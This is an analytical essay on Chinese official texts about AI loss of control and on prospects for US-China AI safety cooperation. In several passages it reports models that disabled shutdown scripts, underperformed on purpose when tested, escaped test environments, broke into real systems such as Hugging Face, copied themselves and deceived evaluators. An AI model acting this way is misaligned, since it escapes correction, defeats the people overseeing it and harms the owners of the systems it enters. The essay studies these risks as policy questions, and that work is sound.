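In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee adopted the decision of its Third Plenum, a blueprint for economic and social policy that appears about once every five years. Few Chinese documents have more authority. One clause covers AI safety. The official English translation is "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", which Sheehan translates more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system."

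Because 安全 can mean either safety or security, Sheehan looked at the text around the clause. It appears in the part on national security, in a subsection on public safety that also covers disaster relief, food, drugs and biological hazards. The decision deals with AI-generated content in a separate section. Sheehan concludes that the leaders meant large-scale dangers to the public, comparable to industrial disasters or epidemics, and that the clause isn't about censorship.

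He is probably right about censorship. But the list is weak evidence that the Party feared losing control of AI. Inspectors can take contaminated milk powder off the shelves without it trying to deceive them, as an AI might. An official explainer published with the decision mentioned AI's risks to employment, privacy and the norms of international relations, which is close to the list from 2017. The *People's Daily* article on "frontier safety technology" came closer to the Western concern, but it has much less authority than the decision.

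The Politburo held another study session on AI in April 2025. According to the official summary, Xi said AI brings risks never encountered before and called for systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi's statements to the Politburo have the highest authority, but he described the goal as he had in 2018, as AI that is "safe, reliable and controllable".

The lecturer this time was Zheng Nanning. Three months later he gave a speech at WAIC, the Shanghai AI conference, with one slide on safety and governance. He argued that AI was already showing an ability to improve itself, and that once it ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". Concordia AI noted that he had not previously spoken publicly about frontier AI safety. Premier Li Qiang, who opened the conference, argued that humanity should always control AI.

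### The standards committee and the leader

The first detailed official description of loss of control came from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. It released the AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024 to implement Xi's initiative, according to the English text in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework does not rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control, The Straits Times reported. All of this except the self-awareness is close to Bostrom's argument.

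Version 2.0 followed on 15 September 2025, during the annual cybersecurity week (Lin 2025, *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management*). It adds an earlier stage to the scenario, a sudden and unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence, which resembles an intelligence explosion. It also adds a principle of "trusted application, preventing loss of control". According to an expert commentary on the internet regulator's website, the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival and development.

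Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found that this version shows growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models. They describe the version as an account of how China's technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks, which is a narrower claim than saying the leadership shares the concern.

In May 2026 the regulator issued joint guidelines for AI agents, which list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning and software vulnerabilities. They say developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions.

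On 17 July Xi himself opened that year's WAIC. He said that AI should "always remain under human control" and that the authorities should pay close attention to its inherent and derivative risks. OpenAI had not yet disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, so Xi wasn't responding to that. He also asked four questions, the first of which was how people should get along with machines once they start to think. The first of his four recommendations was openness and innovation, and the second was safety.

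Xi's speechwriters may have taken the words "inherent" (内生) and "derivative" (衍生) from TC260's framework, though neither word is rare. TC260 uses the first for faults in the technology itself and the second for its wider effects on society. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said in a state television interview, 央视新闻's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), that the framework's first version concentrated on inherent risks and risks from applications, and that the second gave more attention to derivative ones.

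Xi's speech in turn influenced TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), which opens with a sentence from the speech, without quotation marks. The framework's principle on loss of control includes a long sentence about monitoring, early warning and emergency response that appears word for word in both 2026 *Qiushi* texts on AI risk. All three probably copied it from the speech. The sentence keeps the monitoring systems that Xi requested in April 2025, but the goal is now AI that is "always under human control".

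| | Version 1.0 (2024) | Version 2.0 (2025) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When might people lose control? | In the future | After a sudden leap in intelligence | Some warning signs have already appeared |
| What might AI do? | Obtain resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power | Obtain resources, copy itself, seek power | Refuse to shut down, hide its abilities, break out of tests |
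| Is there a principle on loss of control? | No | Yes | Yes, and it now names the behaviour of agents |

Version 3.0 treats part of the loss-of-control problem as a present fault in models. Under inherent risks, it says that models may take permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive evaluators and refuse instructions. A box cites industry reports of models that disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, performed worse on purpose when they noticed a test, or broke into real systems to raise their scores. None of this behaviour requires self-awareness, but Version 3.0 concludes that it makes systems harder to control or interrupt and safety test results harder to trust.

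On the longer-term danger, the preface says AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and asks people to be alert to whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed human prediction and control. The general principles also call for research into agreed norms for dealing with catastrophic risks.

But they make promoting innovation and development the "first priority" (第一要务). The inherent risks include the danger that "individual countries" will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. American trade policy therefore falls in the same category of 安全 risk as models that do not follow instructions.

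The framework also isn't law. Wen called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, and thought following it would win customers' trust. According to the official release notice, 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the committee worked with research institutes and companies under the guidance of the internet regulator. Because of the regulator's role, the framework is a good guide to what regulators may ask for next, but it carries far less weight than a Party decision.

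Officials don't always stress the parts that would interest a Western safety researcher. 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), another state television report on version 3.0, quotes experts on contaminated training data, back doors in open-source components and the sharing of responsibility, but doesn't mention loss of control. The committee released version 3.0 on 14 September, the same day that the foreign ministry's spokesman complained of fear-mongering about AI. A day earlier Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, had warned that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure, a danger that would exist even if the models obeyed their owners perfectly.

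### July 2026: paperclips on the *Qiushi* website

Zhong Yan published the first of the two *Qiushi* texts on the journal's website on 24 July, a week after Xi's speech. It begins by saying that something people had long worried about had finally happened, then compares OpenAI's models to a student who climbs out of an exam room and searches the teacher's drawers for the answers.

Zhong Yan then uses Bostrom's paperclip machine to explain why the models did it. They had no malice, Zhong Yan writes, and were only doing their task and removing whatever stood in the way. Even if every sentence an AI produces is safe, Zhong Yan adds, its actions as a whole may not be, because it can combine hundreds or thousands of small operations into a path its designers never imagined. Chinese regulation has concentrated on chatbots' output, and here a Party writer explains why checking that output isn't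 enough.

The text leaves out the part of Bostrom's argument in which the machine resists correction. Zhong Yan concludes that people must think carefully about an AI's goals, permissions and limits, which makes the problem sound easier than in Bostrom's version.

Zhong Yan quotes both sides on the size of the risk. Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of a complete loss of control at 10 to 20%, while Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thought that people who feared an AI takeover were projecting human behaviour onto machines. Zhong Yan sides with those who are worried, calling the risk real and no longer science fiction.

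#### Who gets the blame?

The title is a question about who is to blame, and Zhong Yan mostly blames the United States. Zhong Yan criticises the European Union for regulating so strictly that it holds back innovation, but says the American approach, which relies on the market and pays little attention to safety, is "very likely" to send AI off the rails, and cites the break-in as proof.

One incident at one American company is weak evidence about national policy. Light regulation may have made the incident more likely, since nobody outside OpenAI had to approve the test. But the paperclip story explains the behaviour without reference to any country's laws, and a Chinese model provided a counterexample in August, when Moonshot's Kimi K3 got round the restrictions of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

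Zhong Yan also writes that people must not respond by refusing to develop or use AI. Zhong Yan asks leading companies to proceed cautiously and add guardrails, and developers to keep records that let them trace what an agent did. These requests are sensible, but the text does not name an authority that would check whether companies had met them.

In August the official press was still discussing the break-ins. *当AI开始“越界”* (roughly "When AI starts to cross the line"), a long article by Cao Yuanlong (曹元龙, 2026) for the Party newspaper *Guangming Daily*, added cases from Anthropic and Meta, and a British study in which models went beyond their authorisation in 10 of 122 test runs. The security scholar Shao Pengming (邵鹏鸣) told Cao that AI's ability to act alone had passed a new threshold while safeguards lagged behind, which concerned him more than whether AI had suddenly escaped control. Xiao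 Qian of Tsinghua said that safety and development need each other, but also that in the AI age "not developing is itself the greatest insecurity".

Cao wrote that Hugging Face had stopped the attack with the help of a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. The Straits Times reported only that Hugging Face had used the model to analyse the intrusion. Cao took the story as proof that no company or country can make itself safe alone.

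### November 2026: one sentence in the printed journal

One sentence in the print essay by 青原 (Qing Yuan), published on 16 November, goes further than any of these texts. Qing Yuan warns that frontier models "already show signs of breaking free of human constraint", and that during an intelligence explosion, AI may develop goals that differ from what humans expect and major risks to human survival may even appear.

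This is a short but recognisable version of the Western argument, and it doesn't mention consciousness. The essay uses 智能爆发 for "intelligence explosion", the looser of the two usual terms, but the context makes the meaning clear. Only the claim about signs is about the present, while the rest is about what may happen. The essay doesn't name the models or describe the signs.

#### What surrounds the sentence

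The sentence on extinction comes near the end of a paragraph about risks that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Extinction is the most extreme example in the paragraph's argument for international governance, which ends with the claim that no country can manage such risks alone.

The essay then turns to inequality between countries. It cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital, while most developing countries have little say in the rules. Qing Yuan also complains that the United Nations, the most representative forum, has trouble coordinating the many separate efforts, and accuses "individual countries" of imposing export controls, splitting the supply chain and forming small clubs outside the UN.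 These complaints take up far more space than the danger of losing control.

Qing Yuan proposes that countries share tools for finding and tracing risks, set safety "red lines" that nobody may cross, and keep AI under human control, while leaving industry reasonable room to experiment. Because countries distrust one another, the essay recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Cooperation on these subjects might build trust, but it would not make a self-improving model easier to stop.

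The essay doesn't propose a pause, a slower pace, a limit on recursive self-improvement, or testing of the most capable Chinese models by a regulator before release. It also doesn't specify where the red lines should be. Its list of subjects for long-term international dialogue includes autonomous weapons, algorithms and data protection, but not loss of control.

In a 2025 academic article, the legal scholar Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences cited warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival. He used these warnings to argue for a legal "safety valve" that would let the State Council temporarily stop the development or use of an especially dangerous AI technology, under strict conditions to prevent abuse.

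#### How much weight can it bear?

According to jacquesthibs's post on Trump and superintelligence, Sheehan called this the strongest language about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. TC260 had already described AI competing with humans for control, and the commentary on its second version had mentioned human survival, but those texts came from technical experts. *Qiushi* is the journal in which the Central Committee explains its thinking to Party members. Its editors would not print a claim about human extinction carelessly, and its appearance there makes the subject safer for other officials to discuss.

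The essay can also be read more cautiously. Its byline is probably a pen name, so it lacks the authority of a leader's speech or a Central Committee decision. The passages it quotes from Xi mention opportunities and governance challenges but not extinction, and the writer would probably have quoted a stronger statement from him if there were one. The warning also serves the essay's main purpose, because a danger to all humanity is a good argument for the global institutions that China is promoting, including the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai.

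Both readings can be right, since the editors may believe the warning and also find it useful. The essay is good evidence that the Party now accepts human extinction as a legitimate topic, but weak evidence that the Party has decided to do anything new about it.

### "Medium-low priority"

CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had been much less alarmed a year earlier. Its 58-page report on AI safety, published on 24 November 2025, proposed ranking risks by how much harm they would do, how likely they are and how mature the technology is. Concordia AI has summarised how the method works.

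- Severe risks that are likely and already visible in current systems get high priority.
- Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries get medium priority, because they do relatively little harm but are likely and involve mature technology.
- Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI get "medium-low priority". The harm would be very great, but CAICT considered it unlikely in the near term and the technology immature.
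- Applications still at an experimental stage, or with a limited reach, may get low priority.

CAICT still recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Its position is consistent, but the result depends heavily on how the three factors are combined. Suppose each factor gets a hypothetical score from one to three. Loss of control would get three for severity and one each for likelihood and maturity, a total of five. A chatbot that leaks data would get one for severity and three each for likelihood and maturity, a total of seven. On this scale, the severity score for the end of humanity can be at most three times the score for a data leak.

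If CAICT instead multiplied the probability of each event by the number of people harmed, a small chance of extinction could easily rank first. But nobody knows that probability, and a guess of one in a thousand leads to a very different policy from a guess of one in a billion. Officials with limited budgets may reasonably prefer to address dangers they can measure, but they may also act too late on one that gives little warning.

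The report also found that foreign evaluations tend to stress frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese ones focus on whether models comply with domestic laws, policies and values.

The events of 2026 weakened CAICT's reason for the ranking. Hu Naying (呼娜英, 2026) is deputy head of safety governance at CAICT's AI institute. In the *Xinhua Daily Telegraph* article *AI越界警示* (roughly "A warning from AI crossing the line"), Hu wrote that the recent incidents had exposed a gap between what AI can do and what safeguards can prevent, though they didn't prove that AI is generally out of control, still less that it is conscious. In its own tests, CAICT had found that, under certain conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems.

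Hu's recommendations are more specific than those in either *Qiushi* text. Hu recommends disconnecting the network rather than relying on an instruction not to use the internet. Highly autonomous models should be tested independently before release, and again after a major update or when they receive new tools or wider permissions. Hu also wants a person to confirm any action that involves money, important data or production equipment. Hu doesn't revise the ranking or discuss extinction, but an organisation worried only about distant AGI would have little reason to ask for these measures now.

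### How did the idea get from scientists into the texts?

The idea of losing control of AI most likely entered these texts through experts who advise the government. Sheehan notes that academics fill many of its advisory bodies and have more say in Chinese AI policy than company executives do. Several people who wrote about loss of control also had access to the leadership.

Xue Lan is the clearest link between the Western arguments and the official texts. He chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, whose words on human control closely resemble those in Xi's initiative two years later. In October 2023, the month of the initiative, he co-wrote a paper with Andrew Yao, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others that warned of the possible "marginalization or extinction of humanity". The paper came too late to have influenced the initiative. The norms could explain the initiative's wording, but the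 phrase is simple enough that officials might have come up with it without them.

The Politburo lectures by Gao and Zheng may not explain how loss of control entered Party texts, because both men's public warnings came later. Gao lectured in 2018 and co-wrote his paper on a catastrophic intelligence explosion in 2021. Zheng lectured in April 2025 and warned publicly about self-improving AI that July. The Party doesn't publish the lectures, so outsiders can't tell whether either man raised the danger in them.

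Zheng's words may still have had some influence. His warning that self-improving AI could exceed human forecasts and control closely resembles the preface of TC260's version 3.0, published 14 months later, which has the same two ideas in the same order. The committee's drafters could have heard or read the speech, or worked with people who had. They could also have taken the phrase from the many other people making the argument by then.

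Foreign scientists also had some direct access to officials. In July 2025 Hinton met Chen Jining, the Party secretary of Shanghai and a member of the Politburo. He also met officials at the science ministry, and the official account of that meeting includes his view that AI "must remain under human control". Neither meeting's account specifies which dangers the participants discussed in detail.

Experts also have a channel close to the internet regulator through the World Internet Conference, which the regulator organises. In November 2025 a group at the conference led by Zeng Yi and the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh published a report on "uncontrollable risks that could threaten human survival and development". The group wanted emergency procedures that could include suspending experiments. Ten months later, version 3.0 of the framework promised timely action against risks to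 human survival and development. But that language had appeared in the commentary on version 2.0 before the report came out, and the conference's official summaries barely mentioned AI.

Incidents may have mattered as much as advisers. The examples in version 3.0 come from industry reports, and Zhong Yan cites Bostrom, Hinton, Elon Musk and LeCun but no Chinese scientists. A Party writer who followed the news could have written the July commentary without consulting anyone at Tsinghua.

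Outsiders can see how experts changed the text of one important AI regulation. In April 2023 the internet regulator published draft rules on generative AI that required training data and outputs to be true and accurate, an impossible standard. Chinese scholars held roundtables and published proposed amendments, companies lobbied quietly, and the final version in July adopted many of the scholars' suggestions. Researchers could compare the two versions line by line, but they have only the finished wording of the Party's statements on loss of control.

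## What does this reception mean for cooperation across borders?

Chinese and Western scientists have agreed in writing that AI could end humanity. Their governments have acknowledged a weaker claim, that AI could do catastrophic harm, and they have set up a dialogue and promised to tell each other about serious incidents. None of these statements or agreements requires companies in either country to do anything.

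### What the scientists signed

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are private, unofficial (Track 2) talks between senior scientists from China and the West. At the first meeting, in England in October 2023, the participants recommended "red lines" for AI systems. If a system crossed one, its developer would have to immediately shut down every copy. Developers of the most advanced models would also have to satisfy regulators, during training and before release, that their systems would not cross the lines. The participants asked leading developers to spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, as Wasil and Durgin record.

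The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, specified the lines. No AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help
2. take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence
3. substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction
4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that do serious harm
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines.

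Andrew Yao, Zhang Hongjiang and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua signed a statement for the Chinese side, joining Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio in warning of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes".

Nine months later, researchers at Fudan University reported that a Meta model had copied itself in 50% of trials and an Alibaba model in 90%. They said the models had crossed the red line on self-replication. But the researchers had told the models to copy themselves and given them the necessary software, so one could argue that the copying had human approval and help. Nobody had the authority to settle the question, and both models remained publicly available to download.

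In July 2025 the group met in Shanghai and issued a statement signed by Geoffrey Hinton and Yao, among others. The signatories wrote that some existing systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control. They asked developers for safety assurances before release, and governments for red lines that others could verify, a check the Fudan case had lacked.

The scientists sign as individuals, so their statements aren't binding. But several of the Chinese participants advise the government or run laboratories. Shanghai AI Lab also published its own framework of yellow and red lines the same month.

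### What the governments agreed

In November 2023, China and the United States joined 26 other countries and the European Union in signing the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". That wording is closer to the original argument than anything in the two countries' joint announcements of 2026. The signatories agreed to identify risks together and to keep meeting. At later summits, China and the United States did not always sign the same statements. China did not sign the ministerial statement in Seoul in May 2024. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the main declaration, but the United States and Britain refused.

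The two governments also held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then stopped for two years. In an unofficial exchange on 29 April 2026, before the official talks resumed, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi spoke by video to Senator Bernie Sanders's panel at the US Capitol, alongside Max Tegmark and the computer scientist David Krueger. The participants signed no agreement. Two weeks later, after a summit in Beijing, Trump said that he and Xi had talked about possibly working together on guardrails. *Can China and the U.S. Work Together on Preventing Human Extinction?* (Wong, 2026) mentions both events, but there is no evidence that one led to the other.

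After the Beijing summit, the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Four months later, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two sides had signed nothing on guardrails and that American chips licensed for sale to China still weren't reaching buyers there.

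The dialogue began in September, as part of talks between American and Chinese economic teams. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* that the officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats. At the time, Roytburg (2026) noted in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was still rejecting guardrails in public. When Xi's state visit to Washington ended, both governments announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

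*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while the State Council announced an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents". The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text doesn't use it.

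Neither announcement defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that by mid-November nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

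#### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The American account comes mainly from Bessent, who described the meeting on television the next day, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account is Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which the Chinese government published on its website.

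| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | Both leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions | Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI always remains under human control |
| Military AI | The agreement was among the major achievements of Trump's trip | Not mentioned |
| Trump's reply to Xi on AI | He agreed | Not mentioned |
| Competition | American laboratories must keep their lead | Not mentioned |

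The accounts hardly overlap, though they don't contradict each other. Bessent described an agreement that covers only the military. Xinhua reported a much broader aim, but attributed it only to Xi. A Chinese general could truthfully say his government has never confirmed the military agreement, and an American company could say its government never accepted the broader aim.

Trump reportedly said that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but without defining it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on minimum guardrails but did not list them. The same day, Trump told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could hold AI back, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Neither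 Bessent nor Xinhua said whether officials had held the round of dialogue due that month.

### Is the shared language worth anything?

Some people think that because experts in both countries already describe the same dangers, negotiators could skip arguing about whether losing control of AI is possible. They could begin with who should call whom and which tests to run.

The best-known evidence for this is a study by Wasil and Durgin, who collected public statements on extreme risk by leading figures in both countries up to 2024. Some of the statements match closely. For example, Fang Binxing and Bengio both described instrumental convergence. Fang warned in 2020 about machines that harm people to protect themselves. Bengio told the US Senate in 2023 that a system with a goal that implies keeping itself going has, in effect, a goal of survival, and that people could lose control of it within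 a few years.

The study can't show how common such views are, because Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks and deliberately left out the debate about how likely those risks are. A search like this can find matching statements in both countries even if few people in either hold the view. The speakers don't match well either. The American list includes senators and Congressman Don Beyer, who thought that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of human extinction was too high to ignore. Nobody on the Chinese list could vote on a law, and its warnings about extreme risk come from scientists and a standards committee.

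The American half of the study is also out of date. In 2024 four senators (two Republicans, a Democrat and an independent) proposed a framework for extreme AI risks. In 2026 the president called existential fears about AI a "sick conspiracy" to help China. Anyone who had predicted American policy from the study's statements would have been wrong, and there is no reason to expect Chinese statements to predict Chinese policy any better.

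More specifically, sceptics complain that China uses the language of safety to gain a role in international decisions and access to technology. Wasil and Durgin's own quotations give this some support. Xi's 2023 initiative calls for every country to share in AI's benefits and for developers to make the technology available on open-source terms. But the American quotations also serve a national interest. One bill in the study would set AI standards with "like-minded" countries, a phrase that usually excludes China. Both count as support for international cooperation, though the Chinese initiative would increase China's access to technology and the American bill could reduce it.

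China's national safety association also fits the sceptics' account, because it deals mostly with foreigners. AI Frontiers suggests that giving it more work at home would be stronger evidence that the leadership is concerned. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke (2026) thinks the English version of TC260's latest safety framework was clearly meant for Western readers. As the China Media Project has argued, Chinese officials who promise "AI safety" may mean censorship.

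There is suspicion on the Chinese side too. Thorbecke reported in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that, before the September talks, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV warned that safety talks could become another way to contain China. The US did little to ease this suspicion when its Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

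People who sincerely share a fear can still draw opposite conclusions from it. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the kind of risk that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers might need to "speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too, though he also wanted balance. Amodei would take the same risks as a reason to slow down.

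The sceptics are right that a government gives up little by signing a statement like the Bletchley Declaration. An act that required a real sacrifice would be better evidence. For example, a government might delay a model from one of its own leading companies because of the risk of losing control of it, or tell its rival about an embarrassing failure before anyone else found out. Neither government has publicly done either of these at the other's request.

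Partners can cooperate without being sincere, though sceptics sometimes assume otherwise. Two drivers who care nothing for each other can still agree to keep to the right, because either would be hurt in a crash. Much of AI safety involves a similar shared interest. If a badly contained Chinese model took over computers across the internet, many of them would be American, so the United States gains when a Chinese laboratory gets better at containment, whatever the laboratory's reasons. This argument has limits, because some safety research also makes models more useful. For example, training a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it a better product and perhaps a better weapon.

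Thorbecke's suggestion for the talks fits this view. She wants each side to see enough of what the other fears, and what it does about those fears, that neither can use suspicion as an excuse for reckless speed. She doesn't ask them to trust each other. She also wants the talks kept separate from the economic contest, which will be difficult because trade negotiators held them in September.

### What would "human control" require?

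Xi, Bessent and the scientists have all called for human control, so "AI must remain under human control" looks like the easiest sentence for the two governments to agree on. But nobody could check whether either government was complying with that sentence as worded. To make it checkable, they would have to specify at least the following.

| To be settled | Questions for the United States | Questions for China |
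|---|---|---|
| Which systems? | Does "SI" mean the most capable models, or any AI? | Does the rule cover weapons, and models that anyone can download? |
| Which humans? | Must an officer approve each strike, or only the operation? | Is it the user, the company or the state? |
| What is control? | What does a person have to know and do to be "involved"? | Is it the ability to stop a system, or to make it follow content rules? |
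| What is the evidence? | What could Chinese experts see of unreleased American models? | What could American experts see inside Chinese laboratories? |

#### The military version

Bessent gave two versions of the military rule in one interview. In the first, humans must be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". In the second, no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement.

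The two versions differ greatly. Both navies have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person would be too slow. The first version would forbid this, while the second probably wouldn't. But the second would also allow a general to launch a thousand drones in the morning and let them choose their own targets until evening, because a human began the operation.

The word "involved" is just as vague. If a system proposes a target every ten seconds and an officer approves each one, a human is involved in every decision but has too little time to think about any of them. A meaningful rule would set a minimum review time, list what the officer must see, and protect an officer who refuses. Even then, neither army would let the other inspect its command software to check compliance. Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026)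 that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had made a narrower promise in November 2024, when they affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country could verify that the other was keeping this promise either, but it covered only one decision, and both had strong reasons of their own not to let a machine make it.

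#### The civilian version

For civilian models, the two governments could turn the sentence into a testable requirement, such as that a developer must be able to stop every running copy of a model within ten minutes, even when this would prevent the model from finishing its task. If testers succeeded in 300 out of 300 attempts, they could be 95% confident that attempts to stop the model would fail less than about 1% of the time under the same conditions. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate was below one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 successes in a row.

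That is a lot of testing, but a computer can do most of it. It is harder to ensure that the tests take place "under the same conditions". Some models already behave differently when they notice a test, according to TC260's own framework. A model that meant to resist a real shutdown would also have good reason to accept a practice one.

The definition of human control would also favour one side. Chinese companies release the weights of many of their best models, and after that nobody can stop every copy. If control means that the developer can stop all copies, much of China's AI industry would fail the test as soon as it released its models. If it means that whoever runs a copy can stop that copy, the same models may pass. American companies mostly keep their weights private, so they would find the first definition easier to meet. But they also use powerful models internally before releasing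 them, and a rule that applied from the start of internal use would be more of a burden to them. Each government can therefore support human control and still reject every precise definition the other proposes.

### Which kinds of cooperation need agreement about extinction?

Many officials in both countries don't believe that AI could wipe out humanity, but some forms of cooperation don't require them to. Incident reporting and limits on misuse require the least agreement about extinction. Shared evaluations require a little more, joint red lines more still, and a slowdown the most. But the easiest measures would also do the least to stop a superintelligence.

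#### Incident reporting

A government can cooperate across borders if it believes that AI systems sometimes fail in ways that affect other countries, even without a view on why they fail or how much worse the failures could become.

It is difficult to get anyone to use the channel. Thorbecke recalls that during the 2023 crisis over a Chinese balloon above the United States, China declined the Pentagon's call on a crisis line. Reporting an AI incident is more awkward than answering a call, because the government has to admit that one of its companies lost control of a system, and may reveal the weakness that the system exploited. Delays happen even between allies. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal in June 2026, and the technology outlet Information Age reported that the Australian government was not told until September.

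The two governments also have to set a threshold for warning each other. A channel limited to cross-border harm would not have covered the attack by OpenAI's agents in July, because the target was an American company. Yet Chinese laboratories that train similar agents could have learned a lot from an early account of it. A rule that included near misses would be more useful, but governments would first have to learn about them from their own companies.

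Thorbecke mainly objects that an alert comes after the event. She would add direct exchanges between companies and researchers, who may understand the technology better than regulators do. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments need to be in the habit of talking before an emergency occurs. This is a good reason to use the channel for minor incidents, even if it can't prevent a major one.

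#### Limits on misuse

Cooperation to stop third parties from misusing AI would make sense even to someone who thinks loss of control is science fiction. Neither the Chinese nor the US government wants terrorists to use AI to make a biological weapon. Xi told Trump in September that the two countries could jointly guard against misuse, and the founding document of China's safety association calls for cooperation to keep AI away from terrorist organisations. Wong proposes that the two governments track and neutralise dangerous AI agents developed by third parties.

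Cooperation against misuse works less well when each government suspects the other of it. Bessent described Chinese models as "dangerous" because people were using them in cyberattacks, and gave that as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead. An agreement on biological weapons is therefore more likely than one on hacking, which both governments do themselves. Models that anyone can download would weaken either agreement.

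#### Shared evaluations

Testers can share methods without agreeing about what the results mean. Shanghai AI Lab, for example, already uses British testing software. Bessent's plan to exchange testing methods would move some of this sharing into official talks.

The two sides need some agreement about danger to choose what to test. Wong wants a Track 1.5 committee, made up of officials and outside experts, to keep a joint list of tests for hazardous autonomy, power-seeking and hostility to humans. An official who thought a machine could never seek power would see no point in paying for a test for power-seeking. But officials could support the test without believing that AI threatens human extinction, as long as they thought the behaviour possible and worth measuring.

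Sharing results is harder than sharing methods. A detailed account of how well a model attacks computer networks shows a rival what the model can do, and perhaps how to do it. American law adds an obstacle. In March 2025 the US government put the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped to organise the scientists' 2024 meeting in Beijing, on its Entity List. The listing bars American organisations from trading with the academy or transferring technology to it. AI Frontiers points out that it doesn't forbid non-commercial contact. But the limits are unclear for a technical subject like AI, so a cautious American researcher may avoid contact altogether.

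#### Joint red lines

Anyone can support two of the five Beijing lines, the ones on weapons and cyberattacks. The other three, on self-improvement, power and deception, make little sense to someone who doesn't believe a system might one day act against the people who run it.

The red line on self-improvement has also become harder to keep since 2024, when hardly any company was close to doing what it forbade. Leading companies in both countries are now automating their own research. The wording allows self-improvement with explicit human approval and help, so a company could argue that one engineer's signature on a training run is enough. If governments accepted that argument, the red line would stop almost nothing. If they required people to understand and approve each significant change, they would slow the whole industry.

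#### A slowdown

Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) argue in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country is ready to slow down, though the two have plenty to talk about. The U.S.-China dialogue covers testing and incidents but includes no commitment to slow development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

A slowdown depends on beliefs about extinction because each side has so much to gain by cheating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secretly speeding up would bring a country a benefit of 10, and that the other country's response would do it 30 units of harm if it got caught. Cheating is worthwhile unless the chance of getting caught is more than one in three. If the country's leaders also believe that racing exposes their own people to an expected harm of 4, the benefit of cheating falls to 6, and a chance of just over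 one in five is enough to deter them.

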